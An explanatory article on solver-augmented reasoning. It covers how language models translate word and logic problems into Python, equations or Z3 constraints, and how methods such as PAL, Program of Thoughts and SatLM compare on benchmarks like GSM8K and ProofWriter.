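# Solver-augmented reasoning: language models that translate problems into formal languages, and where the translation fails

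## What a solver adds to a language model

Solver-augmented reasoning is a method for answering questions that need exact logic or arithmetic. A language model translates the question into a formal language, for instance as a Python program, a set of equations or a list of logical formulas. A second program, the solver, then computes the answer by following fixed rules of calculation or inference, so the same input always gives the same output. The method took shape in 2022 and 2023, when language models could write code and formulas fluently but still made mistakes in long calculations and deductions. Models have improved greatly since then, and many of the early measurements describe outdated systems. Because the solver's computation is reliable, most of the difficulty is in the translation.

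### Prompts, chains of thought and votes

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could do many tasks by continuing a prompt that contained a few examples. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To translate a sentence into French, a user writes several English sentences with their French versions, adds the new English sentence and lets the model continue. This is a few-shot prompt, and in the paper it usually had 10 to 100 examples. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The examples don't change the model's parameters. Early solver-augmented systems translate problems into formal languages in the same way. Their prompts show a few problems with their formulas, and the model continues the pattern with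 a new problem.

Few-shot prompts worked poorly on problems with several steps until researchers put the steps into the examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two prompts with the same example question: if Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, how many does he have now? One prompt gave only the answer, 11. The other also gave the working: 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts ended with a new question: if a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, how many does it have? The model answered 27 after the first prompt and 9, which is correct, after the second. The working that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought.

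Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had written for problems in GSM8K. GSM8K is a collection of school word problems published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In 46% of the solutions, the reasoning was nearly right, apart from a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or a missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. A calculator or solver fixes calculation errors but helps much less when the model has misunderstood the question. A side experiment points the same way. Prompting the model to write only an equation before its answer improved results on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues thought the GSM8K questions were too hard to turn into an equation without some reasoning in words first.

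A model can also produce many chains of thought for one question, because it picks each next word partly at random. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem and kept the most common final answer. This majority vote raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. They hypothesize that correct solutions reach the same answer even by different routes, while wrong ones reach different answers. The vote therefore removes errors that vary between samples, but if a model misreads a sentence the same way in most samples, the majority answer will reflect the misreading.

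### What a solver computes

Solvers come in several kinds. A SAT solver works on formulas made of true-or-false variables. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, also handles numbers, functions and structures such as lists, and decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. A theorem prover such as Prover9 works in first-order logic, a formal language with predicates ("x is a cat"), connectives ("and", "not", "if … then") and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". For a model that writes Python, the interpreter serves as the solver.

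Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy caught 46 fish in total. Ann caught 6 more than Bob, and Cy caught twice as many as Ann. How many did Bob catch? If a, b and c are the three catches, the constraints are a + b + c = 46, a = b + 6 and c = 2a. Substituting for a and c gives b + (b + 6) + 2(b + 6) = 46, which simplifies to 4b + 18 = 46, so Bob caught 7, Ann 13 and Cy 26.

A set of constraints is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets all of them, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The three equations in the fish problem are satisfiable because a = 13, b = 7, c = 26 meets them all, but adding the constraint b > 7 makes them unsatisfiable. Premises P entail a conclusion Q if Q is true in every case in which P is true. Because there may be infinitely many such cases, a solver uses a refutation test, which relies on the fact that P entails Q exactly when P together with not-Q is unsatisfiable. In the fish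 problem, adding b ≠ 7 to the three equations leaves no solution, which proves that 7 is the only possible answer.

The same test settles questions with no numbers in them. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every wild turkey belongs to one of six types, Tom is a wild turkey, and Tom belongs to none of five named types. Adding "Tom is not an Ocellated wild turkey", which rules out the sixth type, makes the premises unsatisfiable, so the answer to whether Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey is "true". The premises do not mention Joey, so they are satisfiable with "Joey is a wild turkey" and also with its negation, and the answer to whether Joey is a wild turkey is "unknown".

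A system that must decide whether a conclusion Q is true, false or unknown runs the solver twice, once on the premises with not-Q and once on the premises with Q. If both runs return "unsatisfiable", the premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so a system that ran only the first test would report "true" whatever Q is.

The solver's guarantee is strong, but it covers only the formulas the solver receives. Suppose the model reverses one comparison and writes b = a + 6 instead of a = b + 6. The constraints now reduce to 4b − 18 = 46, and the solver returns 16. Nothing looks wrong, since Ann has 10 fish, Cy has 20, and the total is 46. The answer is provably correct for the constraints the model wrote, but it is wrong for the original problem. A formalization, the formal text that the model writes, is faithful if it means the same as the original problem.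 The solver cannot check this because it never receives the original problem.

### Parsing, planning and execution

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into three stages. Parsing turns the text into a formal description of the facts and the question. Planning finds a sequence of steps from that description to the answer. Execution carries out those steps. In the fish problem, parsing yields the three equations. The plan is to write Ann's and Cy's catches in terms of Bob's, subtract 18 and divide by 4. Execution is the arithmetic, 46 − 18 = 28 and 28 / 4 = 7. The main methods differ in how many of these stages they leave to the model.

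| Method | Parsing | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | model | model | model |
| Program-aided reasoning | model | model | interpreter |
| Declarative specification | model | solver | solver |

With chain of thought, the model does everything in prose, including the arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues had already moved some of the arithmetic to a calculator in 2021, because their models often miscalculated. They trained the models to write small marked-up calculations, and the calculator filled in the results.

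In program-aided reasoning, the model writes a procedure and an interpreter executes all of it. PAL is the best-known system of this kind. For the fish problem, the procedure might be the single line b = (46 − 18) / 4. The interpreter will do the division correctly, but the model has to do the algebra before it can write the line. If the model subtracts 6 instead of 18, the interpreter returns 10 without an error message.

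SatLM has the model write a declarative specification, which states what must be true of the answer but not how to find it. The model writes down the three equations and marks b as the unknown, and the solver does the algebra as well as the arithmetic.

The value of this last handover depends on how badly models plan. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) measured planning separately from single deductions, using GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. They generated small worlds of categories, such as "each cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is not herbivorous", and asked whether a statement about one individual was true. Because they had generated the sentences from formulas, they could convert the model's reasoning back into formulas and check every step. The individual steps were mostly valid, but the models had trouble choosing when several valid steps were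 available. Asked whether Fae the cat is not herbivorous, a model might get as far as "Fae is a carnivore" and then conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help. Often it never returned to the steps that would answer the question, a failure that a solver's search avoids.

Ye and colleagues also argue that parsing a problem is easier for the model than solving it, because a specification stays closer to the problem's wording than a solution does. This advantage shrinks when the wording already lays out the solution in order, as it does in most GSM8K problems. They accept that a procedure may suit such problems better.

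### From the question to the reported answer

A complete system turns a question into a formula, the formula into a solver verdict, and the verdict into a reported answer. The solver performs only the second of these steps.

Translating a question into a formula can fail in two ways. A syntactic failure is a formalization that does not parse or run. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4, a formula that contains the condition y > 9 but no quantifier introducing y. The solver rejects it with an error message, so the failure is visible. A semantic failure is a formalization that runs but states a different problem. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and produced the constraint Dan > Eve, which is syntactically valid.

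A solver can help detect some semantic failures. If the model miscopies Ann's lead over Bob as 5 and requires whole numbers of fish, the equation becomes 4b = 31 and the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable. If the model omits the sentence about Cy, Bob's catch can be anything from 0 to 20, and a check for a second solution reveals the error. But the reversed comparison that gives 16 passes both checks.

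When a solver fails on a formula, it usually returns no verdict. Formulas with quantifiers or products of unknowns can take a very long time to solve, and systems set a time limit. Wrong verdicts are less of a concern because many solvers can also output a certificate, such as a proof of unsatisfiability, that an independent program can check.

A system must translate the solver's verdict back into words before it can report an answer. Pan and colleagues use fixed rules where the mapping is simple and a language model where it is not. This step is easy to get backwards, because in a refutation test "unsatisfiable" means that the conclusion follows. The certificate does not protect against this error. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that it covers the verdict but not the sentence in which a model reports it.

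### Two measures and their product

Accuracy, the share of all problems that a system answers correctly, does not reveal where the errors arise. Researchers therefore report two further numbers. The execution rate is the share of problems for which the system gets an answer from the solver. Accuracy when executed is the share of those answers that are correct. Their product is the overall accuracy:

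accuracy = execution rate × accuracy when executed

If 80 of 100 problems run and 60 of the 80 answers are right, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Two results from 2023 show that a low score can come mainly from formalizations that don't run or from programs that run but give wrong answers. On a set of law school admission puzzles, Pan and colleagues got an answer from the solver for only 32.6% of GPT-4's formalizations, and 60.0% of those answers were right, for an overall accuracy of 19.6%. Ye and colleagues tested program-aided reasoning with an OpenAI code model, code-davinci-002, on GSM8K problems that call for systems of equations. There, 95.8% of the programs ran, but only 45.2% of their results were right, for an overall accuracy of 43.3%. Error messages could not have helped correct those wrong results, because the programs ran without errors.

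The product holds only if a problem without a solver answer counts as wrong. When the formalization fails, many systems fall back on chain of thought or a guess. A chain-of-thought fallback raises accuracy on the law school puzzles from 19.6% to 43.0%, so chain of thought produced more than half of the correct answers.

Accuracy when executed overstates the share of faithful formalizations, because a wrong formalization can reach the right answer by luck, about half the time on a true-or-false question. It can also mislead comparisons between systems, since they may run on different problems and one that runs only on the easy ones will look good. Definitions of the measure vary as well. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) can discard formalizations that yield no answer or several answers, and counts a problem as not executed if none remain.

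### The main benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a small number of benchmarks, public collections of problems with reference answers.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems by human writers, 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Most need no explicit variable, so the fish problem is harder than a typical item.
- CLUTRR, by Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, consists of short family stories. Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd takes his son Jim to a baseball game: how are Brett and Jim related? The chains run from 2 to 10 relations. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports a small trained module that was right on 1,039 of 1,048 stories when it received the relations as a graph. From the text it did worse, so its errors came from the reading.
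- ProofWriter, by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, has facts and rules in templated English ("If someone is blue then they are kind") and questions that need up to five steps of deduction. In the version that most solver papers use, the answers are true, false and unknown.
- PrOntoQA is the set of generated category worlds from Saparov and He. All its questions yield to one rule, applied repeatedly: if every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. The answers are true or false.
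- FOLIO, the source of the turkeys, has 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises. Computer science students and researchers wrote them in natural English, with a first-order formula for every sentence, so researchers can test a model's translation as well as its answer.
- AR-LSAT takes 2,046 questions from the Law School Admission Tests of 1991 to 2016. According to *AR-LSAT* (2021), most of the puzzles put people in order, divide them into groups or assign them characteristics such as time slots. Each question has five options and asks what must or could be true or false. GPT-4 with chain of thought got 35% right. Ni and colleagues measured 95.65% for Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, also with chain of thought, and they found errors in the benchmark's own labels.
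- ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which a list of clues fixes, for example, who lives in which house and keeps which pet. The puzzles come in graded sizes, and in *ZebraLogic* (2025) the accuracy of the models of that time fell steeply as the puzzles grew.

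## Programs that compute the answer: program-aided reasoning

Chain of thought leaves every calculation to the language model. *PAL* (program-aided language model; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) kept the step-by-step prompts but had the model write the steps in Python, so that an interpreter could do the calculating. Running code is now an ordinary feature of AI systems, although strong models no longer need it for the grade-school problems on which Gao and colleagues first tested it.

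### How PAL works

A PAL prompt differs from a chain-of-thought prompt in its worked examples, which leave out the answer and give the working as code, with explanations as comments. In this style, the example about Roger's tennis balls might read:

```
# Roger's balls at the start
balls = 5
# He buys 2 cans with 3 in each.
new_balls = 2 * 3
# Add the two amounts.
answer = balls + new_balls
```

The answer, 11, appears nowhere in the example. The model follows the pattern and writes a program for the new question, again without an answer. The interpreter skips the comments, runs the other lines and returns the value of `answer`. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished it. They pointed out that a system could also run the program in pieces and feed each result back to the model, and many later systems do this.

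The model still does everything that calls for understanding. One question in the object counting task lists furniture, fridges and vegetables, including two potatoes, two onions and a cabbage, and asks how many vegetables there are. The model writes a Python dictionary of the five kinds of vegetable and their quantities, leaving out the furniture and fridges. The interpreter adds the quantities and returns 7. If the model had forgotten the cabbage, the interpreter would have returned 6, with no sign of a mistake.

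### The fish problem in Python

A PAL program for the fish problem might look like this:

```
# Ann caught bob + 6 fish.
# Cy caught 2 * (bob + 6) = 2 * bob + 12 fish.
# Together they caught 4 * bob + 18 = 46 fish.
bob = (46 - 18) / 4
print(bob)
```

Python prints the correct answer, 7.0, but all the algebra is in the comments, which Python ignores. The model had to solve the equation before it could write the fourth line, and the interpreter did only one subtraction and one division.

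If the model drops Cy's 12 extra fish when it adds up the catches, the line becomes `bob = (46 - 6) / 4` and Python prints 10.0 without an error. Checking this result against the question would expose the mistake, since catches of 10, 16 and 32 fish add up to 58, not 46. The program doesn't make this check because it contains the steps for computing the answer, not the conditions the answer must meet.

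### Results with Codex

Gao and colleagues ran most of their tests with Codex, OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Object counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" introduces GSM-Hard, a variant of GSM8K that replaces one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. On GSM-Hard, chain of thought lost almost two thirds of its GSM8K accuracy, and PAL lost about a seventh.

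Large numbers could have hurt chain of thought by making the arithmetic too hard or by confusing the model about what to do. Gao and colleagues compared the model's working on both versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them the working was nearly identical, so arithmetic was the main fault. In one question, a rink has 75 bumper cars, of which 12 are red, 2 fewer are green, 3 times as many are blue as green, and the rest are yellow. Codex correctly calculated that 23 were yellow. In the hard version, with 9,318,738 red cars, it took the same steps but got the last subtraction wrong by more than nine million. Using larger numbers in the worked examples raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

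The rink question also shows a weakness of GSM-Hard. The hard version still has 75 cars in total, so the correct answer is a negative number of yellow cars. Another weakness is that most of the reference answers come from PAL. Where PAL had solved the original question, Gao and colleagues put the new number into its program and ran it again. They resampled programs for the questions it had missed, and worked out the last 50 by hand. A program that had reached the original answer by luck would supply a wrong reference answer, which PAL is more likely than chain of thought to reproduce. They checked 25 of the programs and found them all correct, so this bias is probably far too small to explain a 38-point gap.

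On ordinary GSM8K problems, PAL's advantage over chain of thought was smaller, and it shrank further with a majority vote over 40 samples, where PAL reached 80.4% and chain of thought reached 78.0%. The vote probably removed many of the arithmetic errors that an interpreter would have prevented.

### Program of Thoughts and Faithful Chain of Thought

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, published nearly the same method as PAL in the same month. They argued that models can't reliably do long calculations in text, because a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. With Codex, the two methods scored almost the same on GSM8K (71.6% for Program of Thoughts, 72.0% for PAL) and on GSM-Hard (61.8% and 61.2%).

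The main difference is that Chen and colleagues also gave the model SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. For the fish problem, a program could declare `bob` as an unknown, set `ann = bob + 6` and `cy = 2 * ann`, and ask SymPy for the value of `bob` that makes the total 46. The model never has to isolate the unknown, so it can't make the algebra mistake that gives 10. The program is still written in Python, but it moves from a procedure towards a declarative specification. On a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the largest gains over chain of thought came on equations, repeated calculations, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics. The two methods performed about equally on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry.

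Program of Thoughts also works with just an instruction and no worked examples. In that setting the model tended to go back to reasoning in the program's comments, so Chen and colleagues lowered the probability of the "#" character, which starts a comment. For some questions the program computes only an intermediate result. If it finds that two trains leaving at 11 a.m. meet after 2.05 hours, for example, a further prompt has the model convert that number into a time of day.

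Chen and colleagues tested the method on financial questions too, where the numbers run into millions. On FinQA, the program method scored 64.5% and chain of thought scored 40.4%, even though the scoring allowed chain of thought small errors. They also read 198 failures on another financial dataset. In 47% the program used a wrong value, in 33% the wrong formula, and in 15% both. An interpreter can't detect any of these errors, because each program is a valid calculation of something other than what the question asked.

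In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a different aim. A model's answer does not always depend on its chain of thought. In one GSM8K solution, the final answer was 0, a number that appeared nowhere in the working. Lyu and colleagues wanted an explanation that the answer does depend on, and this is what they mean by "faithful". A formalization is faithful in a different sense, when the code matches the question, and they concede that the translation into code remains opaque.

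In the method of Lyu and colleagues, a language model splits a question into subquestions, notes how these depend on each other and which words of the text support them, and answers them in code. It writes Python for word problems, Datalog (a logic language for facts and rules) for some factual questions, and a planning language for a robot's household tasks. On the family stories of CLUTRR, Codex scored 58.9% with this method and 48.5% with chain of thought. On questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, it scored lower with this method, 63.0% against 72.5%. Those questions mostly test knowledge, and Codex had seen little Datalog. Of the errors they examined there, 29% were syntax errors.

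### Where the gain came from

In these experiments, most of the gain came from running the code. When Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and then state its result without an interpreter, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, not far above the 19.7% it scored when answering directly. Lyu and colleagues made a similar change, and accuracy fell by 50.8 points. Chen and colleagues found that adding a calculator to chain of thought raised Codex's accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.4%, because the calculator's rigid rules missed many of the calculations in the text.

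The wording of the program also affects accuracy, although it doesn't change what Python computes. When Gao and colleagues replaced names such as `money_left` with single letters in their prompts, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain of thought reached in the same comparison. Adding explanatory comments to the single-letter programs raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues saw almost the same drop, from 71.6% to 60.2%. Meaningful names presumably help the model keep track of which quantity in the question each variable stands for.

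Requiring the solution to be a single expression hurt performance more. PAL fell to 47.8% with one-line programs, and Program of Thoughts fell to 45.8% when the model had to write the final equation directly. So in both methods the program also serves as a chain of thought. The model plans while it writes, and it loses that help when it has to write the finished formula at once.

The method also needs a model that writes code well. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI text model, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K problems and chain of thought solved 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8% and chain of thought solved 46.9%.

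### Code execution as a standard tool

PAL no longer beats chain of thought on grade-school problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested both methods on 1,000 such problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. PAL solved 97.2% and chain of thought 97.9%. On versions with changed names and numbers, the scores were 95.5% and 96.6%. Kutakh argues that the model now does this arithmetic reliably in text, so the remaining mistakes are in setting up the problem, and an interpreter then "executes the wrong solution with certainty". The differences are too small to show that code reduces accuracy. The test also favored chain of thought somewhat, since the PAL runs forced the model to start with code, and Kutakh notes that the problems may have been in the model's training data.

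Code still helps a great deal with heavier computation. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 algorithmic tasks, including long arithmetic, shortest paths and optimization under constraints. Each model answered by reasoning in text, by writing a program and simulating its execution, and by having Python run the same program. Text scored 17.2%, simulated code 17.4% and executed code 48.8%, so almost all of the gain came from running the code. The gain was largest on NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact method that works in every case. Text scored 17.6% on these and executed code 69.7%.

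The six models were small or already dated, so Tong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 of the problems. Executed code beat text by 54.0% to 42.6% with GPT-5.4 and by 77.5% to 52.7% with Opus. The Opus result is weak evidence for executed code because the percentages cover different numbers of problems, 138 for executed code and 330 for text. Out of all 350 problems, Opus solved 174 with text and only 107 with executed code. GPT-5.4 still solved more with executed code, 175 to 149.

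When code from the six main models was executed, 70% of the failures were programs that ran but returned a wrong answer. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts.

Most systems now let a model alternate between reasoning in text and writing code, using the output of each piece of code to continue its reasoning. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces this practice from PAL and Program of Thoughts to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct final answers and the model learns to use the interpreter through that training.

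Training of this kind has raised scores on competition mathematics. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an interpreter beat text reasoning on AIME, an American high-school competition, and on a set of olympiad problems, where a problem counted as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded. The trained model's performance dropped sharply when the researchers took the interpreter away, so it had come to depend on the tool. In *AgentMath* (2025), a model with an interpreter wrote 2,500 to 5,000 fewer tokens (word pieces) per problem than a text-only model and needed about a quarter as many steps of reinforcement learning.

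*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason to expect code to stay useful as models improve. Some algorithms take too many steps to carry out in text within any practical limit on output. A loop that runs a million times takes two lines of Python, but a model that works through it in text has to write out every pass, however good its arithmetic is.

Developers now often report mathematics scores obtained with code execution. OpenAI enabled a Python tool when it tested GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, but allowed no tools on a set of graduate science questions. Scores obtained with tools measure the model and the interpreter together, which is not always appropriate. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects to results obtained with a Python tool on AIME and HMMT, two student competitions, because contestants are meant to work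 by hand. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can sometimes find it by trying every case, without the insight that the problem tests.

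## Constraints that describe the answer: SatLM

A Python loop that tries every case needs little insight into the problem, but the model still has to decide what to try and write the loop. If the model writes constraints instead, the solver does that job. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches by who does the searching, which is the model in a step-by-step program and the solver when the model writes constraints.

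Ye and colleagues built SatLM on this division of labor in May 2023. They used one solver, Z3, for every task they tested, from school arithmetic to law school admission puzzles, whereas Lyu and colleagues had used a different language and solver for each kind of task.

### What the model writes and what Z3 finds

SatLM's prompt for arithmetic has eight worked examples. Each one pairs a problem with a specification that contains no answer and no solution steps. For the fish problem, the specification might read:

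```
ann = Variable()
bob = Variable()
cy = Variable()
# Ann, Bob and Cy caught 46 fish in total.
ann + bob + cy = 46
# Ann caught 6 more than Bob.
ann = bob + 6
# Cy caught twice as many as Ann.
cy = 2 * ann
# How many did Bob catch?
result = bob
solve(result)
```

`Variable()` declares an unknown, and the last line marks the query, the quantity to find. In the lines between, the equals sign states an equation. In Python it stores a value, so Python would reject `ann + bob + cy = 46` and could not run `ann = bob + 6` until `bob` had a value. *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers* (He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues, 2023), published a month before SatLM, describes a similar system for arithmetic and gives this limitation as a reason to move away from Python programs.

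A short script converts the model's text into input for Z3. Ye and colleagues kept the syntax close to Python because models had seen so much Python in training. They kept the sentences as comments because this made the translations more accurate.

The solver's task fits in one formula:

∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

Φ is all the constraints together, V the variables in them, Q the query and a the answer. The formula means that, whatever values the variables take, the query equals a if the constraints hold. Z3 has to find the a that makes this true. In the fish problem Q is `bob`, and a = 7 works because every assignment that meets the three equations gives Bob 7 fish. Assignments that break an equation don't matter, because the implication is true for them whatever a is. With a = 8 the formula is false, and the catches 13, 7 and 26 are the counterexample.

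In practice, Z3 looks for one assignment that meets the constraints, and SatLM reads the query's value from it. This establishes the answer only if no other solution gives the query a different value. Z3 must also find an assignment, because contradictory constraints make the formula true for every a.

Running Z3 on a specification can therefore have four outcomes. Z3 may find a single answer, find that the constraints are unsatisfiable, or find several solutions, in which case Ye and colleagues call the specification ambiguous. It may also return an error because the text doesn't parse or the time limit runs out. A Python interpreter can detect only this last kind of problem.

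### Four translations of the fish problem

The table shows Z3's results for three faulty translations and the correct one. The last row uses a slightly different problem, in which Ann caught 5 more than Bob and the total is 43, so the correct answer is still 7.

| What the model writes | What the constraints reduce to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences, correctly | 4b + 18 = 46 | 7, correct |
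| Nothing for the sentence about Cy | 2b + 6 + c = 46 | ambiguous, no answer |
| "Ann caught 6 fewer than Bob" | 4b − 18 = 46 | 16, wrong, no warning |
| "Ann caught 5 fewer than Bob" (total 43) | 4b − 15 = 43 | no whole-number solution, no answer |

Without the sentence about Cy, catches of 13, 7 and 26 fit the constraints, and so do catches of 16, 10 and 20.

The last two rows contain the same misreading, but it is noticeable in only one of them. If Ann's lead is k, the correct constraints reduce to 4b + 3k = total and the reversed ones to 4b − 3k = total, so the reversed answer is always 1.5k too high. When k is even, that answer is still a whole number of fish and Z3 returns it like any other, so the error is noticeable only when k is odd and the answer is a fraction.

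Even then, the specification has to declare the catches as whole numbers. Z3 has separate types for integers and reals. A Wellesley College lesson on the solver illustrates the difference by looking for a number whose square lies between 4 and 9. Z3 finds no such integer, but 2.5 works if the number can be real. With real variables, the constraints in the last row have the solution 9.5, 14.5 and 19, which adds up to 43, and the system outputs that Bob caught 14.5 fish.

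Ye and colleagues include a case like this among their examples of wrong answers. Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big bell, and rings both 52 times in total. The small bell's count is meant to be a third of the big bell's plus four, which gives 36 rings for the big bell. The model multiplied by four instead of adding it, so its constraints give about 22.3 rings for the big bell. Requiring whole numbers would have exposed the mistake, but SatLM can't do that everywhere because it would also reject correct specifications with fractional prices or weights.

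### Constraints against programs

For their main comparison, Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the Codex model on which Gao and colleagues had tested PAL. They used greedy decoding, which takes the model's most probable next word at each step, giving one output per problem. They gave all three methods the same example problems. They also replaced one of PAL's original examples with a problem that calls for equations, which raised the program method's score on the equation problems from 36.1% to 43.4%, so SatLM's advantage did not come from a poor prompt for the program method.

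| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Programs | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Sys | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| ALGEBRA | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| CLUTRR | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| ProofWriter | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |

GSM-Sys contains 547 GSM8K problems whose reference solutions set up equations. Ye and colleagues found them by searching for phrases such as "let x be". They checked a tenth of the set by hand, and about 80% of those problems involved a system of equations. ALGEBRA contains 222 problems that He-Yueya and colleagues took from two algebra textbooks.

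In one of the prompt examples, Jeff buys 6 pairs of shoes and 4 jerseys for $560, and a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes. The specification states those two facts as two equations. The program has to compute the price of a pair of shoes as 560 / (6 + 4 × 1/4), an expression that doesn't appear in the question and comes from substituting one equation into the other and factoring.

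In the textbook problems, the order of the wording can mislead the model. He-Yueya and colleagues give the example of Bob, who tells Alice that if she gives him 3 apples and then takes half of his apples away, he will have 13 left. To find how many he has now, a program must double 13 and then subtract 3, which gives 23. PAL's program added 3 and then doubled, which gave 32, the same wrong answer as chain of thought. Their own system wrote an equation for each event in the order of the story and used SymPy to work backwards, which gave the right answer.

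Their results make the SatLM numbers more credible, because a separate group found the same pattern with the same model but its own prompts and a different solver. Constraints scored 76.3% on ALGEBRA, where PAL scored 56.2% with its better prompt. On GSM8K they scored 69.4%, about level with PAL's original prompt at 70.2% and behind the improved prompt at 73.3%. He-Yueya and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K fell to 57.5% when the model had to put the whole problem into a single equation instead of writing equations one at a time.

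Logic problems are hard for a program because it has to pick the right rules and put them in order. Another of SatLM's prompt examples, for ProofWriter, has six rules and asks whether the bald eagle visits the dog. The proof uses the fifth rule, then the sixth, first, third and fourth, and a program has to apply them in that order. The specification can list all six in the order given, including the one about kindness, which the proof doesn't use. Ye and colleagues used a version of ProofWriter in which every statement is either true or false, so the 99.7% score there is not comparable with scores on the three-answer version. Planning is also hard for a program on CLUTRR, because the prompt's examples need at most three steps and the test stories need up to ten.

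### Why the lead disappears on GSM8K

Most GSM8K problems give their quantities in the order a solution uses them. In one, a wallet costs $22, a purse costs $3 less than four times as much, and the task is to find the total price. A program computes the purse's price as 22 × 4 − 3 and then adds 22. A specification contains the same two steps as equations, so the solver has no planning to do. Its arithmetic is also no better than Python's.

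It is also easier to leave a condition out of a specification than out of a program. In one GSM8K question, three numbers add up to 500, the first is 200 and the second is twice the third. The model defined the total as the sum of the three numbers but never set it equal to 500, so any number satisfied the constraints. A program would have to use the 500 to compute an answer.

Ye and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the probabilities the model assigned to its own output, assuming that a more natural translation is more probable. The specifications were more probable than the programs on GSM-Sys and CLUTRR, and slightly less probable on GSM8K. This matches the accuracy scores, but it covers only three datasets, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong translation.

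The deficit on GSM8K is 0.9 points, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, several times the size of that deficit, and describes the benchmark as saturated. So the two methods were level there. With a majority vote over 40 samples, SatLM led 84.8% to 82.4%. Ye and colleagues explain that a single specification gives an answer less often than a program does, but its answers are more often right, and drawing many samples fills in the missing ones.

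The pattern held across models and prompts. With three different sets of worked examples, SatLM led by 26 to 30 points on GSM-Sys and trailed by 0.3 to 1.2 on GSM8K. Its lead on GSM-Sys was smaller with GPT-3.5-turbo, at 63.4% against 51.2%. With code-davinci-001, an older and weaker model, both methods failed on most of GSM-Sys (16.5% and 15.5%), and a solver is little help when the model can't write the constraints.

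OpenAI stopped supporting code-davinci-002 not long after these experiments. The paper's code release, *SAT-LM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), includes the model's stored outputs, so others can still recompute the scores.

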